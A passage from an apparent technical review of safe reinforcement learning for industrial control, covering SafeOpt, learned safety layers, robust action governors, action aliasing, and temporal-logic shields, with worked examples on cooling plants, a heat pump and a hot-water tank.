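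SafeOpt estimates the score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions. For every setting x, including untested ones, the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings the agent has tried and large far from them. The agent uses a cautious estimate, the lower confidence bound:

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

The factor β sets how cautious the estimate is. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

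ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two.

Suppose the score is how many degrees the air is below its limit, so that h is 0, and that this margin changes by at most 0.5 °C for each percentage point of fan speed. At the known safe speed of 80%, the lower bound on the margin is 5 °C, so the agent can accept every speed down to 70%. It tests 70%, finds a lower bound of 3 °C and accepts speeds down to 64%. If the bound at 64% is 1.5 °C, it can go only to 61% next, because a smaller margin allows a smaller step.

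The agent always tests the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. It considers settings that might enlarge the set, even if they can't be the best, because settings at the edge often score poorly. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with an agent that picked the safe setting with the highest plausible score. On some of their artificial test functions, that agent never tested the poor settings at the edge and so missed better ones beyond them.

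SafeOpt's guarantee is a chance constraint over the entire search. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one within a chosen tolerance of the best it can safely reach. This covers more than the ten-minute runs of Lu and colleagues, but for a simpler problem in which one experiment does not affect the next. The paper's tests used artificial functions, film ratings and recorded data on spinal stimulation in rats, so they provide little evidence about industrial plants.

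### A heat pump on a vehicle test bench

A heat pump in a battery electric vehicle comes closer to industrial equipment. In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) tuned one in cabin-cooling mode. Their agent chooses the setpoint for subcooling, which is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. A local controller then adjusts the expansion valve to reach that setpoint. The reward is the heat pump's efficiency minus a penalty for missing the desired air temperature.

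The constraint applies to a state, the pressure at the compressor outlet, which must stay below 21 bar under the compressor's operating guidelines. Engineers also supplied a safe starting setpoint of 15 °C, known from similar systems, and a minimum of 3 °C. They did not know the highest safe setpoint, which varies with the weather.

The agent uses a Gaussian process only to predict the reward and decide which setpoints are worth testing. To stay safe, it uses a barrier function, a quantity that rises steeply as the pressure nears its limit. It first tries 15 °C and half a degree to either side to find which direction raises the pressure. It can then move freely in the other direction. When it moves towards the limit, it makes the size of each step beyond the tested range inversely proportional to the barrier function. With the values in the paper, the step is down to about 0.18 °C when the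 pressure is 1 bar below the limit, where the agent stops.

This is a weaker basis for safety than SafeOpt's. Garg and colleagues assume that pressure only rises, or only falls, as the setpoint increases. If pressure also rose at low setpoints, the agent could take a large step to an unsafe setpoint. They tuned the step size by hand, warn that too large a value can push the pressure over the limit, and give no probability of staying below it.

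In simulation, they compared the agent with two others that could choose any setpoint from 3 to 40 °C. One chose at random, and the other always tested the setpoint with the most uncertain reward.

| Exploration method | Experiments | Time | Distance from best setpoint | Kept the pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 18 | 1.5 h | 0.3 °C | yes |
| Uncertainty-driven | 22 | 1.83 h | 0.5 °C | no |
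| Random | 25 | 2.08 h | 0.2 °C | no |

The safe agent took 18% less time than the uncertainty-driven agent and 28% less than the random one. Some of this saving probably comes from searching a smaller range, since the other two agents also ran experiments above 25 °C, where everything was unsafe. The paper gives one result per method, so it is hard to tell how much the times would vary between runs.

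The best setpoint was 24 °C, and the safe agent ended at 23.7 °C, a difference of 1.25%. It stopped there because the pressure had come within 1 bar of the limit. This margin kept the agent from reaching the best setpoint but reduced the reward by only 0.1%.

The team then tested the method on a real vehicle in a climate chamber at 35 °C, once with the 21 bar limit and once with a stricter limit of 19 bar. The agent stayed within the limit both times. It settled on setpoints of 15.3 and 14.8 °C, compared with the best setpoint of 14.4 °C, and its reward was within 2% of the best possible. In the first test it tried eight setpoints, including one as high as 18.7 °C.

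These bench tests barely tested the safety mechanism, because the best setpoint was close to the safe start and far from the pressure limit. According to the paper, the pressure would reach a 21 bar limit at a setpoint of 21.2 °C and a 19 bar limit at 25.3 °C. These two temperatures look swapped, since a stricter limit should be reached sooner, but the best setpoint was far from both.

The agent also learns only from steady conditions. It waits until the subcooling has been steady for two minutes, then averages its readings over one minute. A brief pressure peak on the way to a new setpoint would not appear in that average but could still exceed the limit.

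### Where the smoothness and noise figures come from

Lu and colleagues replace smoothness with the stricter assumption that the plant is linear. SafeOpt assumes only smoothness, but users must put a number on it, and so far they have mostly guessed. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of replaced the proven value of β with a rule of thumb, such as 2 or 3, which voids the safety guarantee. With β at 2, the bounds cover about 95% of cases at one setting, but the guarantee requires them to hold at all settings and in all rounds. When they ran SafeOpt with such a rule 10,000 times on an artificial function, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting.

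The formula for the proven β includes a bound on the function's RKHS norm, a single number for how strongly the function varies overall. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot at present derive a reliable bound from what they normally know about a plant. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on L and a maximum measurement error. If the measured margin is 3 °C, the error is at most 0.5 °C and L is again 0.5 °C per percentage point, the agent may move up to (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5 percentage points. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try, so a poor fit slows the search but does not make it unsafe.

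*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proposes estimating the norm from data with a safety guarantee. Estimating L from experiments on the plant is circular, because those experiments already have to be safe. But L has a physical meaning, such as bar per degree of subcooling, so an engineer can take a generous value from physics or a detailed simulation and compare it with similar machines. L is therefore easier to justify than the norm, though neither is easy to obtain.

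Noise assumptions can also fail. Lu and colleagues assume Gaussian noise of constant size, and most safe versions of this kind of search assume something similar. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that real noise often depends on the setting and can include rare, very large errors. They draw many samples of the noise and use the largest as the bound on the error. For one measurement, 459 independent samples give 99% confidence that the error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the largest sample. Their algorithm draws more samples as the search goes on, so the confidence holds for all rounds together. It requires a way to sample the noise, and they tested it only in simulation.

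Fouling is a problem for these methods too. The safe set in SafeOpt never shrinks, so settings that the agent accepted when a condenser was clean remain in the set after fouling raises the pressure. Changes in the weather have the same effect on the heat pump, and Garg and colleagues held the weather constant during each search.

A known safe setting is easy to find in a data centre, where more cooling is always safer. In some chemical reactors, too little cooling lets the reaction run away, but too much can slow it so far that unreacted material builds up and later reacts all at once. Engineers there have to know a safe starting setting between these extremes from experience with the same process.

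### Safe settings the agent never finds

Suppose a pump vibrates dangerously between 1,400 and 1,600 rpm and runs smoothly on either side. An agent that starts at 1,200 rpm and uses SafeOpt's rule will never try 1,700 rpm, however long it explores. The rule would accept 1,700 rpm only if the margin at some speed below the band were larger than L times the distance from that speed to 1,700. But the margin can change by at most L per rpm, and it falls below zero inside the band, which is closer than 1,700. The margin at any speed below the band is therefore always too small.

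Sui and colleagues define success by what the agent can reach from the seed set, the settings known to be safe at the outset. They start with this set and add every setting the rule could accept if the agent knew each score to within a small error, repeating this until no more can be added. SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best setting in the resulting set, which may be far worse than the best safe setting overall.

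In the linear model of Lu and colleagues, the safe settings can't have a gap between them. If two constant settings both keep the expected temperature within its upper limit, every setting between them does too. The model is risky if the real plant has such a gap, because a linear model that fits well on both sides of the pump's vibration band would predict that the band is safe.

An engineer who knows that a second safe region exists can add one of its settings to the seed set. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) goes further by requiring a seed set varied enough that its results no longer depend on what the agent can reach step by step. For the pump, someone would still have to know that 1,700 rpm is safe before the agent begins.

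*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent look for other safe regions itself. SafeOpt assumes that nobody can interrupt an experiment once it has started, which is rarely true of a machine. GoSafe first explores around the seed and learns which states a known safe controller can still recover from. It then tries controllers it can't yet certify, and switches to the safe one when the machine reaches the edge of those states. It also scores each run by its worst moment, so even a brief peak counts.

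Baumann and colleagues demonstrated GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device that balances a rod on a rotating arm. The method depends on measuring the state often enough to switch to a backup controller in time, and on no damage occurring before the switch takes effect. It can reach distant regions, but it needs the backup controller that a single safe setting was supposed to replace.

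## The learned safety layer: correcting each action before it is carried out

In the fan coil and heat pump studies, the agent worked out a range of safe settings and stayed inside it. Such a range holds only while conditions stay roughly the same. If they change from minute to minute, as when a data centre's server load varies, every action needs a fresh check. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposed a safety layer for this, with data-centre cooling and robots in mind. The layer predicts how a proposed action will affect a safety measurement, such as a temperature. If the predicted value is over the limit, the layer changes the action just enough to bring that value back to the limit.

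The safety layer computes the corrected action directly from a formula, so it can handle continuous settings such as fan speeds and valve positions. Masking would be hard to use here because software can't check infinitely many settings one by one.

### Predicting and correcting

The prediction is

c′ ≈ c + g(s) · a

where c is the current reading, c′ the reading one step later and a the list of control values that make up the action. The list g(s) holds the sensitivities, which are the changes in the reading per unit of each control. A small neural network computes them from the state s, since a valve may have more effect in some conditions than in others. Engineers train the network on logged data to minimise the squared error of the prediction. They need only the state, the action and the next state for each step, and don't have to know what rule the plant's operators or old controllers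 were following.

If C is the limit, the corrected action a* is

λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g))

a* = a − λg

The numerator is the predicted reading minus the limit. If it is negative, λ is 0 and the safety layer leaves the action unchanged.

Suppose the reading is 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C and there are two controls with sensitivities g = (2, −1), so raising the first by one unit warms the air by 2 °C and raising the second by one unit cools it by 1 °C. The agent proposes (1.5, 0.5). The predicted reading is 24 + 3 − 0.5 = 26.5 °C, which is 1.5 °C too high. Since g · g = 4 + 1 = 5, λ is 1.5/5 = 0.3. Subtracting λg from the proposed action gives (1.5 − 0.6, 0.5 + 0.3) = (0.9, 0.8), and the new predicted reading is 24 + 1.8 − 0.8 = 25 °C.

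Of all the actions that meet the predicted limit, the safety layer selects the one closest to the proposed action. Which action is closest depends on the units, so an engineer has to decide how a 1% change in a valve compares with, say, a 10 rpm change in a fan.

Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as inputs. It also corrected unsafe actions, but each correction required an iterative search with several settings to tune. Making the prediction linear in the action reduces the correction to a few lines of arithmetic.

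### Four tasks in a physics simulator

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, not on a cooling plant. In two of them, the agent set the velocity of a ball to follow a moving target, along a line in one task and inside a cube in the other. In the other two, it steered a spaceship to a target with thrusters, in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. Leaving the permitted region or touching a wall counted as a violation and ended the episode. The ball stood in for heat transfer, and the spaceship for heavier systems with inertia, such as pumped water.

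For each task, the researchers trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained an agent with and without the safety layer, ten times each. For comparison, they trained agents with a penalty for going near a boundary and tried six widths for the penalised zone.

| Method | Violations | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 0 in all 40 runs | fastest in all four tasks |
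| Reward penalty | frequent at every width tried | better than no protection with the ball, worse with the spaceship |
| No protection | frequent | never learned the spaceship tasks |

Part of the learning advantage comes from the task design. A violation ended the episode, so a spaceship without the safety layer rarely reached the target, its only source of reward.

The count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions, each of which ended at a time limit or a violation. Dalal and colleagues compare ending an episode at a violation to having a conservative backup controller take over a plant at a limit set below the dangerous one. A plant without such a controller could not collect this data safely.

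Real logs may also be less informative than random actions, since they cover only the settings that earlier controllers used. This seems to matter, because in the paper the safety layer performed worse when the random action stayed fixed for a whole episode, even though the network's predictions became more accurate. A low prediction error on logged data is therefore weak evidence that the layer will correct actions well.

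### Several limits, slow effects and wrong sensitivities

The formula assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. In the example, suppose the second control also raises a pressure, which is at 9.0 bar with a limit of 9.7 bar and a sensitivity of 1 bar per unit. The original proposal leads to 9.5 bar, so the pressure needs no correction. But the temperature correction raises the second control to 0.8 and the pressure to 9.8 bar, which is above its limit. The nearest action that meets both limits is (0.85, 0.7), but finding it requires solving for both limits together.

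General-purpose solvers can handle several limits at once, but they need more computation at every step. Dalal and colleagues also suggest merging limits, for example by predicting only the distance to the nearest wall. Merging two limits in their simplest task gave similar results. Assuming that only one limit matters at a time is reasonable for an agent among obstacles, because usually only one wall is close, but in a plant, temperature and pressure often approach their limits together.

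**An action's effects must also appear within about one step.** The gas turbine violates this assumption, so a one-step check can miss damage that is already unavoidable. Dalal and colleagues deal with inertia by setting the layer's limit inside the real one. The margin was a tenth of the region's width on each side for the ball, and 0.05 for the spaceship, where the corridor walls were 1 apart.

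The margin has to cover how far the reading can move before a correction takes effect. If chilled water takes three minutes to reach a coil and the air is warming by 0.4 °C a minute, the reading rises another 1.2 °C after the layer acts. A delay also distorts the sensitivities, because a network trained on one-minute changes would learn that the valve has almost no effect. Suppose it learns (0.02, −0.01) instead of (2, −1). At 24 °C the layer then leaves the proposed action unchanged. At 25.5 °C it computes a correction of (−21, 10.5), which no real valve could carry out. The formula has no limits on the controls, so engineers have to add them.

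The prediction also leaves out changes that happen whatever the agent does. With every control at zero, it predicts a constant temperature, although the servers are still producing heat. Similarly, a spaceship with its thrusters off keeps drifting towards the wall. In the spaceship tasks, the margin probably prevented many of the collisions by making the layer push the ship back hard once it crossed the inner line. An engineer could account for these changes by adding a learned drift to the current reading and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged.

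The layer treats the learned sensitivities as exact. If the first control's true sensitivity is 2.5, the corrected action (0.9, 0.8) leads to 25.45 °C instead of 25 °C. The method has no error bound that engineers could use to choose a safety margin.

### A safe set from a model with bounded errors

The Robust Action Governor makes the same kind of least-distance correction but starts from a model whose errors have a known bound. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, developed it at the University of Michigan and Ford. Their model is linear:

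x′ = Ax + Bu + Ew

Here x is the state, u is the action, and w is a disturbance that represents everything the model leaves out. Engineers must know A, B, E and a range that always contains w.

Before the agent starts, software calculates which states are safe. It starts with the set of states that break a limit, then adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, some disturbance within the range can push the system into that set. It repeats this step with the enlarged set. The states that never enter it form the safe set. From each safe state, at least one action keeps the system in the safe set under every disturbance within the range. During operation, the governor picks the action of this kind that is closest to the agent's proposal. It only needs to check one step ahead, because the safe set already excludes states from which the agent cannot guarantee staying within the limits.

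Li and colleagues tested the governor on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a distance of 1 to 2 seconds. The agent could accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², and the lead car at up to 1.5 m/s². The safe set depends on these limits, as a simplified version with a fixed minimum gap shows. If the agent's car is closing at 6 m/s when the lead car starts braking fully, full braking by the agent reduces the closing speed by 1.5 m/s every second. The cars get 12 m closer before the closing speed reaches zero, so at this closing speed, any state in which the gap exceeds the minimum by less than 12 m is outside the safe set. If the lead car could also brake at 3 m/s², the agent could not reduce the closing speed until the lead car stopped.

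Across 20 training experiments, the agent with the governor never broke the distance limits, while an ordinary agent broke them often at first and occasionally even after training. Each correction took about 30 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a car and for almost any process plant.

A different test result was very unlikely, because the bound of 1.5 m/s² and the lead car's movements both came from one standard city driving cycle. An emergency stop would exceed the bound, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Li and colleagues also stopped the backward calculation after ten rounds, or five seconds of driving. Unless the set being calculated had stopped growing by then, the safe set still contained some states from which a later failure was unavoidable.

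Dalal and colleagues' method needs logs and does not guarantee safety. Li and colleagues' method does, but it needs a model and a bound on the model's error. In a cooling plant whose pipes foul over the year, a bound wide enough to stay valid may leave the agent little freedom to choose its actions, as the fan coil's model error did.

### Different proposals, same executed action

Correcting actions also affects how well the agent learns. In the temperature example, the proposals (1.5, 0.5), (1.9, 0.3) and (2.9, −0.2) all become (0.9, 0.8). The plant responds identically to each, so the reward doesn't reflect that the third proposal was much further from safe than the first. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and show that its effect depends on where engineers put the correction.

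Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks, a critic and a policy. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow an action. Training shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises this estimate.

Engineers can treat the correction as part of the environment, as Li and colleagues did. The agent then learns the value of the actions it proposes, before they are corrected. All three proposals above have the same true value, so an accurate critic is flat along the line that connects them and provides no gradient to move the policy back towards the safe set. A less accurate critic may still have some slope there, which can help.

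The alternative is to treat the correction as the last step of the policy. The critic then rates only executed actions, and training must calculate how a change in the proposed action changes the executed one. A change along the direction (2, −1) has no effect, because the correction cancels it, however good or bad the critic is. With a single control there is no other direction, so the agent learns nothing from a corrected action.

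Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. Training is also identical for algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution and use a critic that rates only states. Training differs for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state.

Three remedies use the size of the correction, which differs between proposals even when the executed action is the same. The squared distance from the proposed action to the executed one is 0.45 for (1.5, 0.5) and 1.25 for (1.9, 0.3).

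- With the correction in the environment, engineers can subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward.
- With the correction in the policy, they can add the distance to the quantity that training minimises. This pulls proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further, and ignores later corrections.
- Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic for corrections in the policy, which predicts the total of all future penalties. It can move proposals into the interior of the safe set.

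They compared these on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building that had to stay between 18 and 24 °C. The table gives average total rewards for deterministic policies, using the best of four penalty weights. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | In environment | In policy | In environment, with penalty | In policy, with better remedy |
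|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, correcting actions in the environment worked clearly better than correcting them in the policy in three of the four tasks. With a remedy, correcting in the policy worked as well or better, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The last column somewhat overstates the results with a remedy, because it shows the best of eight variants (two remedies with four weights each) and results varied widely between runs.

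In the building task, the layer corrected about 17 actions per simulated day when the reward included no penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, it corrected none, but the average reward fell to −23.1. The agent had learned to stay well away from the limits, although running close to them can save electricity.

In the quadrotor task, the layer still corrected about 194 actions per run after the agent had trained without a penalty, compared with 46 at the highest penalty weight. An agent that relies on the layer this heavily is unsafe as soon as someone switches the layer off or a faulty sensor gives the layer wrong readings. Engineers should therefore check how often a trained agent needs correcting as well as its violation count.

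### Corrections that keep proposals apart

Another way to avoid aliasing is to change the correction. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) compares projection with a ray mask, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set in proportion to its distance from that centre.

The steam valve from the first section has a range of 0 to 100% and a safe range of 0 to 60%. Projection turns proposals of 75% and 90% into 60%. The ray mask squeezes everything above the centre of the safe range, 30%, into the range from 30 to 60%. It turns 75% into 49% and 90% into 56%, so the agent can tell the two apart. But it also changes safe proposals, such as 50%, which becomes 39%. Walter and colleagues therefore designed a curved version that turns 50% into 48% and 75% into 58%. It changes safe actions less but squeezes unsafe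 ones closer together.

They tested these corrections mainly with SHAC, a learning algorithm that uses the simulator's equations to calculate how a change in the action would change the reward. This makes SHAC especially sensitive to the zero described above. On a pendulum with one control, 2 of 10 runs got stuck with projection, 1 without protection and none with the ray mask. On a quadrotor, the average reward was −157 without protection, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. Adding the correction distance to the training objective brought projection roughly level with unprotected training.

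In a household energy task, the results depended on the learning algorithm. The table gives average rewards for SHAC and for SAC and PPO, two common algorithms that learn from sampled rewards alone. It excludes runs that got stuck.

| Algorithm | No protection | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

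The ray mask worked best for SHAC and SAC but was by far the worst choice for PPO. Walter and colleagues suggest that PPO did poorly with it because the best actions in this task often lie at the edge of the safe set. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the other two algorithms did so well. Engineers probably have to test a correction with the algorithm they intend to use. In the pendulum task, projection made training take 4.5 to 5 times as long, and the ray mask made it take 7.5 to 10 times as long.

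### Looking several steps ahead

The newest of these methods is designed to remove the one-step assumption without a model-based safe set. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train five networks to predict separately whether a walking robot will stay upright for the next H steps. The training data are simulated runs in which the software labels each moment by whether a fall followed within H steps. The method averages only the most pessimistic predictions.

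If an action lowers the predicted safety too far, a formula corrects it. This is the formula of Dalal and colleagues with one addition:

λ = excess / (g · g + σ²/κ)

The excess is now the amount by which predicted safety falls short, σ measures how much the five networks disagree, and κ is a constant. The extra term keeps the correction from becoming very large when the sensitivities are close to zero, but it also weakens corrections when the networks disagree. If the term were 1 in the temperature example, λ would drop from 0.3 to 0.25 and the predicted temperature would be 25.25 °C, slightly over the limit. Plant engineers would probably prefer stronger intervention when the prediction is uncertain, with a backup controller taking over. In the paper, κ is 1,000, so the term has little effect unless the sensitivities are also small.

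Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random pushes. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. With 50 steps, the network was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered rewards and sometimes the success rate. The table compares the network's warnings with those of SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor.

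| | Ju and colleagues | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a fall, flat ground | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Warning before a fall, uneven ground | 25 steps | 17 steps |
| Missed falls, flat ground | 8% | 17% |
| Missed falls, uneven ground | 18% | 25% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7% | 2% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 6% | 1% |

The paper also reports that both predictors are about 60% accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the table, since a predictor that misses 8% of falls and raises false alarms in 7% of safe runs should be right more than 90% of the time. The longer warning is probably the more dependable result.

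The paper reports that the network missed almost one fall in five on uneven ground, which it had not seen in training. The network also has to learn from falls. Ju and colleagues keep examples of falls in a separate memory so that the network keeps training on them after the robot has mostly stopped falling. This guards against the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong. A robot can fall thousands of times in a simulator, but the operators of a cooling plant can't let server rooms overheat that often to collect examples. Dalal and colleagues avoid this problem because their network learns only how a temperature responds to the controls, and an engineer sets the limit.

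## A hot-water tank: rules about when and how often an action may be taken

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues evaluates an action using the current readings. Some rules also depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, no single switch breaks a valve, but frequent switching wears it out, so engineers limit how soon one switch may follow another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues enforce such a rule, along with limits on the water level, on a simulated hot-water storage tank.

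The tank holds 100 litres, and each second the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second. Between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, which the agent can't control. A heater keeps the water warm. Its energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the agent has to learn which levels use less energy. While it learns, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

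### The rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about a sequence of time steps. The tank needs four of them:

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "at every step", and X means "at the next step", so XX means "two steps ahead" and XXX means "three steps ahead". The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". The third line therefore means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it also stays closed for the two steps after that, which makes three closed steps in a row, or three seconds. The fourth line applies the same rule to opening the valve.

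LTL also has F for "eventually" and U for "until". A component called a shield will enforce the tank rules. It handles only safety properties, which are rules whose violation occurs at a definite moment. All four tank rules are safety properties. "The valve eventually opens" is not one, because a valve that has stayed closed so far may still open later.

The three-second rule still allows the valve to switch 28,800 times a day. An engineer who wants at most four openings an hour has to add a count of openings and a clock. If the clock runs in minutes, the count (zero to four) and the clock together have 5 × 60 = 300 combinations to track. A count that resets on the hour still allows eight openings within a few minutes, four just before the reset and four just after.

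### The same command at the same level

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres. Whether the agent may open the valve, or leave it open, depends on what the valve has been doing:

| Valve so far | Open or stay open | Close or stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | no, the level could reach 101 litres | yes |
| Closed for 1 or 2 seconds | no, too soon to switch | yes, the only choice |
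| Open for 1 or 2 seconds | yes, the only choice | no, too soon to switch |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | yes, the level reaches 97 litres at most and the valve can then close | yes |

As with the heater in the first section, the state has to include the history. Here that means the valve's position and how long it has held that position (one, two, or at least three seconds), which gives six combinations. A two-hour rule for a chiller, checked every five minutes, would need a counter with 24 values.

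### From the rules to a list of allowed commands

Software builds the shield before the agent starts, in four steps.

It first turns the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows. For the valve rule, the states are the six histories. From "open for one second", the command to stay open leads to "open for two seconds", and the command to close leads to an error state. A level outside the limits leads to the error state from any state.

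An engineer then supplies a coarse model of the tank that gives the possible next levels for each current level and command. In one second, the level can stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres if the valve is open, and stay the same or fall by up to 1 litre if it is closed. The model has no probabilities and leaves out the heater, because energy use does not affect safety. In the model, the tank is too full above 99 litres and too empty below 1 litre.

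The software combines the automaton and the model into a game. Each second, one player picks a valve command and an imagined opponent picks the most harmful flows within the stated ranges. Alshiekh and colleagues report 602 game states for the tank. This fits six valve histories times 100 levels, plus one state for a broken rule and one for behaviour outside the model.

Finally, the software works backwards from the states in which a rule is already broken, much as Li and colleagues did for cruise control. In whole litres, 100 is too full. A valve that has been open for two seconds has to stay open for one more, so at 98 litres the opponent can already force an overflow. The same is true of a valve that has been open for one second at 96 litres. Opening a closed valve at 94 litres can lead there, so the software removes that command at 94 litres:

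94 → 96 → 98 → 100

If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can rise to at most 95, 97 and then 99 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds in which up to 3 litres can flow out. This is safe at 4 litres, where the level can fall to 3, 2 and then 1, but not at 3 litres. Both limits match those in the paper.

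The result is a table of the allowed commands for every combination of level and valve history. An engineer could have worked out 93 and 4 by hand for this tank. The same procedure applies when several tanks feed each other or a rule links two valves, where calculating by hand soon becomes unmanageable.

### How the limit depends on the flow figures

The shield removes a command only if, under the model, it could lead to a violation that no later command can prevent. Alshiekh and colleagues call this minimum interference. The shield is therefore exactly as strict as the model requires, which may be too strict or too lenient for the real tank. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres a second, for example, opening the valve would be safe up to 95.4 litres, and the limit of 93 leaves usable capacity empty.

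If higher mains pressure raises the inflow to 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can take the level to 100.5, and the tank overflows. The shield does not prevent this, because the game counts behaviour outside the model as a win for the player choosing the commands. Without that rule, no command would ever be safe. If the level sensor can read 2 litres too low, the highest reading at which the valve may open has to drop from 93 to 91.

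The minimum inflow has an even larger effect. An open valve always lets in at least 1 litre a second, which equals the largest outflow. If the inflow could fall to 0.5 litres a second, the level could keep dropping even with the valve always open. The opponent would then win from every level, and no shield would exist. An engineer would learn before any training that the tank needs a bigger inlet or a limit on the outflow.

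### Training behind the shield

A pre-shield masks unsafe commands before the agent chooses, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe command after the agent has chosen it. The agent can also submit a ranked list of commands, from which the post-shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

During training, the agent should receive the valve's history as well as the water level. Without the history, the command "open" at 95 litres would sometimes work and sometimes have no effect, for no reason the agent could detect. A post-shield can also protect a policy that has already been trained without the shield or the valve's history.

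Alshiekh and colleagues simulated a tank whose energy use had several local minima, meaning levels at which it used less energy than at neighbouring levels but not the least overall. Computing the post-shield took less than a second. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, with and without the shield. All the agents reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones did so significantly faster. The reported results are reward curves and do not include a count of violations. A shielded agent could not have caused any violations as long as the simulated tank stayed within the model's flow ranges, so the test provides more evidence about learning speed than about safety.

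They also tested a rule about duration in a small grid world, where a robot could stand on a bomb for at most two steps in a row. The shielded agent reached the best score, but an agent with no shield and a large penalty for unsafe moves never did. In a second grid, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three moves and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected. With a penalty, it learned a worse path. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties for rejected moves often helped, so their effect probably depends on the task and the algorithm.

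### Allowing a small risk

Like the definitions of Hans and colleagues, a worst-case shield has to guard against every possible event, however unlikely. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities and allows any action whose risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library called TempestPy that computes such shields. For a rule that must always hold, it defines the risk of action a in state s as

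risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Pmin(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and Pmin(s′) is the lowest probability, under any policy, of ever breaking the rule from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most δ.

Suppose that in each second the tank's valve is open, the level rises by 2 litres with probability 0.2, by 1 litre with probability 0.5, and otherwise stays the same. Opening the valve at 94 litres causes an overflow only if the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. At 95 litres, two rises of 2 litres and one of 1 litre, in any order, are also enough, which brings the risk to 0.068. With δ = 0.01, the agent may open the valve at 94 litres but not at 95. With δ = 0.001, the limit stays at 93.

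The threshold applies to each decision separately. If the agent opens the valve 100 times at 94 litres, the chance of at least one overflow is about 55%, even though every opening passed the test. Moldovan and Abbeel warned about this accumulation of small risks. Limiting the risk of a whole run requires a chance constraint on the run itself. An unlucky step may also take the agent to a state where no action has a risk below the threshold. The shield then allows the least risky actions, whatever their risk.

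Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world with slippery tiles next to lava, where the agent slipped sideways with probability 0.1. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In a second grid with a patrolling opponent, they assumed that the opponent would move in the most harmful way and set the shield's threshold to zero. The agent learned to avoid the opponent consistently.

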